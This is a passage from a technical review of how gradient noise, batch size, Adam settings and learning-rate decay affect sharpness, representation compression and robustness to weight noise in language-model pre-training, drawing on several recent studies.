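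If larger batches returned a network to the low-noise path, they would not undo an earlier drift in its weights. Suppose small batches had moved the network toward a flatter part of the set of weights with equal loss. Larger batches would slow that drift but not reverse it. The network's loss and outputs would match those of a low-noise model, but its hidden activations and sharpness might not. Vyas and colleagues state that they make no claim about weights, partly because many weight settings can produce the same function.

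Their run was also too short to test for this drift. It lasted about 4,800 steps, whereas 1/η² at a learning rate of 0.0006 is 2.8 million.

Vyas and colleagues recommend restricting theories about the benefits of noise to training on repeated data. This conflicts with the theorem of Liu and colleagues, which applies to fresh data, where noise persists because the masked tokens remain uncertain. The recommendation goes further than the experiments justify, because Vyas and colleagues did not study a model near its loss floor or examine its internal representations. But nobody has shown that the drift in the theorem is fast enough to matter in an ordinary language-model run.

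*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) supports the finding about repeated data. The best batch size for two smaller models rose from 64 to 128 when the training recipe included more regularisation. Noise from small batches had probably been limiting overfitting, and this effect mattered less once the added regularisation did the same. This benefit would not carry over to single-pass training, where overfitting is not a concern.

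### Batch size and the shape of the loss

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested how batch size affects a model's tolerance of noise in its weights. They trained models with 170 million weights on batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens, then moved the weights in a random direction and recorded how fast the loss rose. The loss rose more slowly in models trained on smaller batches, but those models had a higher loss to begin with.

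They explain this as a trade-off between depth and width. In their theory, the probability that training ends in a particular valley is proportional to

exp(−L/τ) / √det(H)

where L is the loss at the bottom, det(H) is the product of the curvatures there, and τ is a noise level proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose that one valley has a loss of 1.00 and a curvature of 100, and another a loss of 1.01 and a curvature of 1. The deeper valley is more likely when τ is below about 0.0043, and the wider one when it is above.

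The formula describes an equilibrium that training reaches only if it runs long enough to move back and forth between valleys, and a real run may be too short. The formula also assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions after the optimiser has rescaled the steps.

All the runs lasted 20,480 steps, so the models with the smallest batches trained on 10 billion tokens and those with the largest trained on 160 billion. The wider valleys in the small-batch models could therefore come from more gradient noise or from less training.

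Zhou and colleagues also repeated the switching experiment with several schedules, and the loss soon joined the same curve whenever they enlarged the batches. Dividing the learning rate by 16 had almost the same effect on the loss as multiplying the batch size by 16. Both results fit the golden path hypothesis. They did not report whether a model that switched from small to large batches kept its wider valley. That result would have helped to distinguish a lasting effect of noise from a temporary one.

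A longer comparison by Merrill and colleagues also suggests that some of the effect of noise on the loss is temporary. A model whose batch size grew during training ended pre-training with a loss 0.0166 lower than a model trained with small batches throughout. After both had trained further while the learning rate fell to zero, the gap shrank to 0.0053.

### Batch noise under Adam

Whether larger batches lead to flatter or sharper regions may depend on Adam's settings. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how many recent steps these averages mainly reflect, about 10 for a value of 0.9 and 1,000 for 0.999.

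Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, calculate how this memory affects sharpness. They measure sharpness by how much the loss can rise when every weight moves by up to a small fixed amount. To first order, this is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Adam then behaves approximately as if the training loss included a penalty on sharpness with the coefficient

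β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂) + C · (noise scale / batch size)

where C depends on β₁ and β₂. A positive coefficient favours flatter regions, and a negative one favours sharper regions.

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first two terms add up to 9 − 999 = −990, so without noise Adam favours sharper regions. Noise favours flatter regions, and with these settings the two effects roughly cancel when the batch is about twice the noise scale. Smaller batches should favour flatter regions, and larger batches sharper ones. If the noise scale is between 0.5 million and 1 million tokens, as Aach and colleagues found late in training, the effects cancel at a batch size of about 1 to 2 million tokens. With β₂ = 0.95, which is common for language models, the first two terms add up to only −10, so the bias toward sharper regions is much weaker.

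The effect of β₂ also reverses around the same batch size. Raising β₂ should lower sharpness with small batches and increase it with large ones. Cattaneo and Shigida tested this on a Llama-style model with 280 million weights, trained in a single pass over 25 billion tokens. They varied β₂ at one small and one large batch size, and the trend in sharpness reversed as predicted. In a small transformer trained repeatedly on the same text, the loss on unseen text followed the same pattern.

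The experiments support the theory but do not test the effect of noise at equal loss. The main comparison varied β₂, which changes how Adam responds to gradient noise, not the noise itself. The theory is also least reliable at the loss floor, because it treats noise as a small correction to the full gradient, which is very weak there. It also approximates training only for a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while drift along the equal-loss set takes a number proportional to 1/η². The team did not examine hidden activations.

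### Representations across batch sizes

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing representations under different amounts of noise. They trained 108 small language models, varying the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and amount of text. They studied the last hidden activations and the unembedding matrix, which turns those activations into a score for each token.

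Their main measure was effective rank, which indicates how many directions a matrix uses substantially. A matrix that uses four of eight possible directions equally has half the maximum effective rank. Smaller batches lowered the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, especially in the smallest models. The researchers suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients of small batches and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions.

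However, the effective rank of the final hidden activations changed very little with batch size. This is some evidence that noise does not strongly affect representations, but two sets of activations with the same effective rank can cluster very differently, and earlier layers might have changed more.

The study also gives little reason to expect that using fewer directions makes a model more robust. Among the smallest models, those with a lower effective rank tended to have a higher loss after their weights were rounded to fewer bits. Weight decay contributed to this pattern, because weak decay produced some of the lowest ranks. Effective rank also varied widely among models with nearly the same loss, ranging from 40% to 80% for one model size at a loss of about 5. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that measures like effective rank mostly reflect training choices rather than performance.

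### Measuring sensitivity at equal loss

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing test of robustness in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained models with 20 to 150 million weights, using either AdamW or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks flat regions of the loss. They then fine-tuned the models on new data, such as computer code, and measured forgetting as the resulting rise in the pre-training loss.

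Models trained with SAM forgot less than models trained with AdamW that had the same pre-training loss, so robustness to changes in the weights can differ at equal loss. In separate comparisons of models trained on the same amount of text, the SAM models were also more robust to random weight noise and rounding. For a model with 60 million weights trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.14 after AdamW and 0.08 after SAM.

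SAM also worked at the end of a much longer run. The team trained an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights on another 50 billion tokens, with and without SAM. Average benchmark scores were nearly equal, at 42.9 and 43.2, but the SAM model lost 40% less of its performance after rounding to 4 bits.

The researchers also varied the learning rate, which affects gradient noise, while SAM is not a form of that noise. Higher peak rates made AdamW models more tolerant of weight noise and rounding, even at ten times the rate that gave the lowest loss. Shortening the final period in which the learning rate falls had a similar effect.

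This is what we would expect from the argument about noise, but there is another explanation. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the largest curvature exceeds about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a high learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions even without noise. Watts and colleagues did not vary batch size, which would have changed the noise without changing this stability limit. These comparisons also did not hold the loss equal across models, and some of the more robust models had a higher loss to begin with.

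### The missing experiment

None of these teams varied gradient noise while matching the loss and the data, and then measured robustness by perturbing the models. A simple way to do this would be to train models with several batch sizes and tune the learning rate for each. With that tuning, the best losses in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) differed by no more than 0.001 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 1 million tokens.

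But tuning the learning rate could also cancel the difference in noise. When noise dominates the gradient, Adam takes random steps of roughly the learning rate η at any batch size B. Over a fixed amount of text, the variance of the accumulated movement is then proportional to η²/B. The best learning rate in that experiment grew as B^0.56, so a batch four times as large would increase this variance by only about 17%. The models would then have almost the same loss because noise had moved their weights by almost the same amount in total.

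A better experiment would start from a single checkpoint near the loss floor and train two copies on the same batches, with the same learning rate and weight decay. In one copy, each part of a batch would get a random weight, with the weights averaging 1. This would amplify the noise without changing the average gradient, the text or the number of steps. Both copies would then train briefly without the extra noise until their losses matched. This should happen quickly, based on the golden path results.

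Researchers could then add random changes of equal size to the weights of both copies and compare how much the loss rises. They would repeat the test with changes proportional to the weights, and with noise in the normalised activations, to rule out a change of scale between layers as the only cause of a difference. Several pairs of runs with different random seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

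Finding no difference after 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 would be evidence against noise as an important cause of robustness in runs of ordinary length. It would not refute the theory of drift, under which changes can take about a million steps.

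## How representations and sensitivity change during large-scale pre-training

Nobody has run a paired experiment on gradient noise in a large language model, so the evidence at that scale comes mainly from checkpoints saved during ordinary training. In these checkpoints, representations keep changing late in pre-training. In some models they appear to compress, while in others they expand or alternate between the two. Models also tend to become more sensitive to random changes in their weights as they train on more text, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Conklin and Smith's argument. The falling learning rate may explain part of this increase in sensitivity.

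### How soft entropy works

Conklin and colleagues measured compression with soft entropy, the estimator from Conklin's thesis. They applied it to each layer in five steps:

1. Scale every hidden vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 reference directions at random.
3. Compute the cosine between each vector and each reference direction, divide it by a small constant ε, and apply softmax. Each vector now has 100 shares that add up to 1, and the nearest directions get the largest shares.
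4. Average the shares over all tokens in the sample.
5. Compute the entropy of the averaged shares and divide it by log 100. A score of 1 means that the vectors are spread evenly over the reference directions.

The entropy of the whole model, H(Z), is the average over its layers. To find how much the vectors reveal about the input, the researchers repeat the calculation for each token x in the vocabulary, using only the vectors that stand for x, and subtract the average result:

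I(X; Z) = H(Z) − Σ_x P(x) · H(Z | x)

Suppose there are four reference directions and two equally common tokens. If the vectors for one token divide their shares equally between the first two directions, and those for the other token between the last two, the total entropy is 1 and the entropy for each token is 0.5. The information about the input is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Replacing the current token with the next one gives the information about the output.

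The constant ε depends on the number of dimensions, d, so that models of different widths can be compared. It is approximately 1/√(2d · ln 100), or 0.0046 for a model with d = 5,120. In that many dimensions, the cosine between a vector and a random direction typically differs from zero by only about 0.014. But a direction whose cosine is 0.014 higher than another's gets about 21 times the share, so most of each vector's share goes to a few nearby directions.

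Soft entropy ignores the length of vectors, so it doesn't count shrinking activations as compression, as other estimates can. When the hidden activation of the two-weight network shrinks from 4 to 1, its direction and soft entropy stay the same. But soft entropy is affected by a component that all vectors share. The vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) point in opposite directions, but adding 10 to the first coordinate of each leaves them only 11 degrees apart. The distance between them is still 2, and the next layer could subtract the shared 10. A growing shared component would therefore count as compression even if the inputs remained just as easy for the network to distinguish.

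### Expansion and compression in OLMo2

Conklin and colleagues measured checkpoints of OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion weights on 10,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. In the 7-billion-weight model, information about the output rose first, then information about the input started to fall as the loss began to level off. This second phase took up most of pre-training. The pattern was similar with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and with two other sources of text.

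The result depends on how much context counts as input and output. When the input was only the current token and the output only the next one, the model lost information about the input but kept information about the output, as the information bottleneck theory predicts. When the researchers counted three or four tokens on each side, the model lost information about both. They suggest that longer stretches of preceding and following text are so similar that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

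Optimality, their measure of how well a model compresses, is information about the output divided by information about the input. It can rise even when a model loses useful information about what comes next. For example, if information about the output falls from 0.08 to 0.06 and information about the input falls from 0.10 to 0.07, optimality rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

The 32-billion-weight model went through the same two phases, but the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, did not. After its initial expansion, it fluctuated and slowly moved away from the theoretical limit. This is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on gradient noise. The smallest model trained on about 4,000 tokens per weight, compared with fewer than 600 for the 7-billion-weight model, so it was probably closer to its loss floor for more of its training. If noisy updates at the floor cause compression, it should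 have compressed at least as much as the 7-billion-weight model, unless some other difference between the runs prevented it.

The order was reversed in Pythia, where the model with 1.4 billion weights compressed while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding at the end of training. All Pythia models train on the same text with the same batch size and number of steps, but that text is only about 7% as long as OLMo2's. Conklin and colleagues conclude that the larger Pythia model was undertrained, and that a model may need a certain size to compress a given amount of data. The Pythia results would fit the argument about noise, since a smaller model should reach its loss floor sooner, but the OLMo2 results do not fit it.

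### A rough theoretical limit

The true information bottleneck limit is too hard to compute for models with large vocabularies, so Conklin and colleagues instead use a straight line where information about the input equals information about the output. They acknowledge that the true limit may lie below this line. For example, suppose a language has only two tokens, and each token repeats the previous one nine times out of ten. A model that keeps the full bit of information about the current token then has only 0.53 bits about the next one, and no representation of the current token can reach the line.

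A model can also end up above the line when only the current token counts as input. For example, in texts that alternate between two randomly chosen tokens, such as "abab", the next token always matches the previous one. A model that stores only the previous token then has all the information about the next token and may have none about the current one. Some of the estimates based on four tokens crossed the line, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of data and to how close the models were to it. Optimality is still useful for comparing checkpoints, but a value near 1 does not prove that a model has discarded everything irrelevant.

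### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models from six families by their average score on six benchmarks, using rank correlations:

| Measure | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

Models that kept less information about the current token tended to score higher, and optimality predicted scores better than either of its two components. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.52 would be about 0.27 to 0.70 if the models were independent, but the real uncertainty is greater because models from the same family share training data and methods. Optimality had almost no correlation (0.07) with scores on a test of following precise instructions.

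The strongest predictor was how much information a model's activations contained about whether people had preferred or rejected an answer. Which information a model keeps may therefore matter more than how much it discards. These correlations don't show that compression improves performance, because better data or a better training method could produce both. They also provide no evidence about noise or robustness.

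### What Conklin and colleagues think causes compression

The OLMo2 study suggests that compression comes from the training objective, which puts pressure on models to represent tokens in context. It does not attribute compression to gradient noise, and it cites Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby for the two phases but leaves out their explanation by diffusion. Conklin's accompanying essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, adds that limited capacity forces a model to forget, because its billions of weights cannot store trillions of tokens.

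Limited capacity prevents a model from memorising all its training data, but does not explain why its activations would lose information about the current input. A tiny network that copies its input to its output stores almost nothing about its training data, yet its activations keep everything about the current input. Limited capacity also does not explain why the smallest OLMo2 model compressed least.

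### Effective rank rises and falls

A study with a different measure found a less steady pattern. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran 15,000 web passages through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia and took the last layer's vector for the final token of each passage. They then computed the effective rank of these vectors:

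effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i · ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the total variance along the i-th main direction. If the variance is split equally among four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

The rank fell quickly at the start, while the learning rate was still rising. It then grew two- to threefold, while the models' predictions came to match the statistics of short phrases in the training data more closely. After that it fell again, while the models became much better at answering trivia questions. These phases were not visible in the loss, which fell almost steadily throughout.

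Later in training, however, the rank of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model showed signs of rising and falling again. In the 1-billion-weight model, rank rose with further pre-training, which agrees with the lack of steady compression that Conklin and colleagues found. The two studies' results differ for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, which compressed according to effective rank but was still expanding according to soft entropy. Both results can be correct, because effective rank describes how variance is distributed in the last layer, while soft entropy describes how much information all the layers contain about nearby tokens. Whether a model is said to compress late in training therefore depends on the measure.

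Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a small model trained by gradient descent without gradient noise. The model had one linear layer that produced features and another that turned them into class scores. It first separated the common classes, which increased the rank. When it began to separate the rare classes, it had too few dimensions to give each its own direction, so it put more of the information into the already dominant directions, which lowered the rank. The rank fell only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. Expansion followed by compression can therefore come from the average gradient alone, although the small model does not prove that this is the cause in language models.

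Even when effective rank is low, the useful information can lie outside the dominant directions. When the researchers kept only the top ten directions in the larger OLMo-2 model, its accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 97% to 16%, but removing those ten left it at 97%. A measure dominated by the directions with the most variance can therefore change a lot without affecting what the model uses to answer.

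### Alternating phases and the formation of features

*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* reports that pre-training alternates between periods when lowering the loss also compresses the model's representations and periods when it expands them. The researchers identified these periods by comparing the gradient of the loss with the gradient of an entropy measure for the representations. The two gradients point in similar directions during compression and in opposite directions during expansion.

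This matters for the argument about noise because it suggests that the gradient of the loss can itself cause compression. The researchers also developed a training method that alternates between lowering the loss and compressing. In GPT-2, it halved the entropy of the representations and improved the loss by 4.8%. On a multiplication task, it improved performance on unfamiliar inputs by 35%. Deliberate compression can therefore help a model generalise, but these results do not show that ordinary gradient noise compresses a model in a useful way.

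*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge and colleagues, 2025) tracks when individual features (patterns of activation that stand for recognisable concepts) appear. Conklin and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their pattern of expansion followed by compression. Agreement in timing makes it less likely that the pattern is only an artefact of soft entropy. But new features can form because they lower the loss, so their appearance late in training is not evidence that noise selected them.

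### Sensitivity rises with more training

Compression is at best an indirect sign of robustness. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested robustness to weight noise directly in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise damaged it.

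They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in natural logarithms. On this scale, the same increase in loss produces a smaller rise in a better model. If noise raises the loss by 0.1, for example, perplexity rises from 50 to 55.3 in a weak model but from 30 to 33.2 in a better one. Since the models trained on more text had lower perplexity to begin with, a larger rise in perplexity means that their loss also rose more, so the choice of scale does not explain the result.

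Up to a point, training on more tokens improved the model's performance after noise was added, because the model started from a lower perplexity. When the noise was large enough, training beyond that point made performance after the noise worse, because the model's greater sensitivity outweighed this advantage. This happened after fewer tokens when the noise was stronger.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. When the fine-tuning learning rate was fixed, models pre-trained on more text lost more of their original ability. The researchers also fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier open model, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. A larger model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, so larger models may decline later, if at all.

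Watts and colleagues found the same trend in models with 60 million weights trained on up to 192 billion tokens. With AdamW, models trained for longer forgot more after fine-tuning on code. At the longest training time, and at equal loss on the code, fine-tuning raised the loss on the original text by about 0.5 for models pre-trained with AdamW and by about 0.1 for those pre-trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. The AdamW models had noisy gradients throughout training, but this noise was not enough to keep them robust.

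### Why learning more can make a network fragile

The rise in sensitivity does not require gradient noise either. Springer and colleagues explain it with a two-layer linear network that learns a mapping from d inputs to d outputs. The mapping consists of independent features with different strengths, and the network learns the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also requires larger weights, and larger weights in one layer amplify errors in the other. If every weight receives noise with standard deviation γ, the new feature adds about 2dγ²σ to the damage. Together, the two effects change the loss after noise by

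σ · (2dγ² − σ)

With 100 inputs and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the noiseless loss by 1 and adds 0.5 to the damage from noise, so it lowers the loss even after noise is added. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 lowers the noiseless loss by only 0.04 but adds 0.1 to the damage. Once the network has learned the strong features, learning each weaker one still lowers the noiseless loss but raises the loss after noise.

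This explanation applies while the loss is still falling, as it was in the language model experiments, so it does not contradict the theorems about drift between weight settings with equal loss. Noise could be moving a model toward flatter regions while new learning raises its sensitivity by more. But these experiments contradict the practical prediction that a language model becomes more robust as it trains for longer. Earlier work by Liu and colleagues found that longer training on artificial text lowered sharpness. Springer and colleagues see no conflict with that result, because training on web text rarely converges.

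### The effect of a falling learning rate

Most runs lower the learning rate toward the end, which could also raise sensitivity. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the problem to this decay. They argue that it moves a model into sharper regions of the loss landscape, which makes the model forget more during fine-tuning. They also cite Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, who found that rounding a model's weights does more damage after the learning rate has decayed.

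Springer and colleagues tried to remove this problem by training a separate model for each number of tokens and lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. But the longer runs still spent more time at low rates. With the cosine schedule they used, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last 20% of training, which is 0.8 billion tokens in a run of 4 billion and 26 billion in a run of 128 billion. If weights become sharper gradually at low learning rates, they had much more time to do so in the longer runs.

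Watts and colleagues' results support this explanation. In a run of 192 billion tokens, they kept the learning rate constant and then lowered it over the final part of training. Lowering it over the last 20% gave the best pre-training loss, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance between learning new material and retaining old material.

Sharpening during learning-rate decay partly fits the argument about noise. If noise keeps a model in flat regions, weakening its effect should let the model move into sharper ones. But lowering the learning rate η also raises the stability limit on curvature, about 2/η, with or without noise. Under either explanation, robustness that depends on a high learning rate may be lost during the decay that usually ends pre-training.

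Fine-tuning experiments by Rofin and colleagues show that the learning rate can also affect representations independently of the training loss. They fine-tuned four models, each with about 1 billion weights, at several learning rates and compared the results at the same training loss. At higher rates, the main directions of the hidden activations turned further away from those of the original model, and the models lost more of their general abilities. A higher rate both lengthens the steps and adds noise to the weights, and the experiments do not separate these two effects.

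### Curvature at a constant learning rate

Zhou and colleagues held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up to avoid the problem of learning-rate decay. The curvature in the steepest directions jumped at the first update, then fell sharply early in training. This fall also occurred with other optimisers and in models with up to 530 million weights. The fall also explains why training starts with a low learning rate. When the researchers raised the rate over only 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled.

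This early flattening is unlikely to be the effect that Conklin and Smith describe. The loss was still far above its minimum, and the main experiments used batches of 7.8 million tokens, so the gradient noise was relatively weak.

Later in training, the region around the weights tended to widen within single runs that used batches of 0.49 million tokens, while training with batches of 7.8 million tokens mainly lowered the loss. This is the best evidence in language models that late training with strong gradient noise can increase tolerance of weight noise. It also suggests that the rise in sensitivity found by Springer and colleagues is not inevitable, at least when the learning rate stays high and batches are small.

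Another test supports the prediction that late training depends mainly on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Dividing the learning rate by 4 and multiplying the batch size by 4 gave nearly the same loss curve as dividing the learning rate alone by 16 or multiplying the batch size alone by 16. Dividing the learning rate by 4 without changing the batch size gave a different curve. The researchers did not report whether the runs with matching loss curves were also equally tolerant of weight noise at the end of training.

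Weight decay makes these results harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues used it in all their runs, and their random changes had a fixed size, whatever the size of the weights. If a normalisation step follows a weight matrix, doubling the matrix leaves the output unchanged but halves the relative size of a fixed random change. A model can therefore seem to become more robust because its weights grow, or more fragile because they shrink. Springer and colleagues scaled their noise to the weights at the start of training, so their results have the same problem. Adding noise in proportion to the current weights would show how much of either trend comes from a change of scale.
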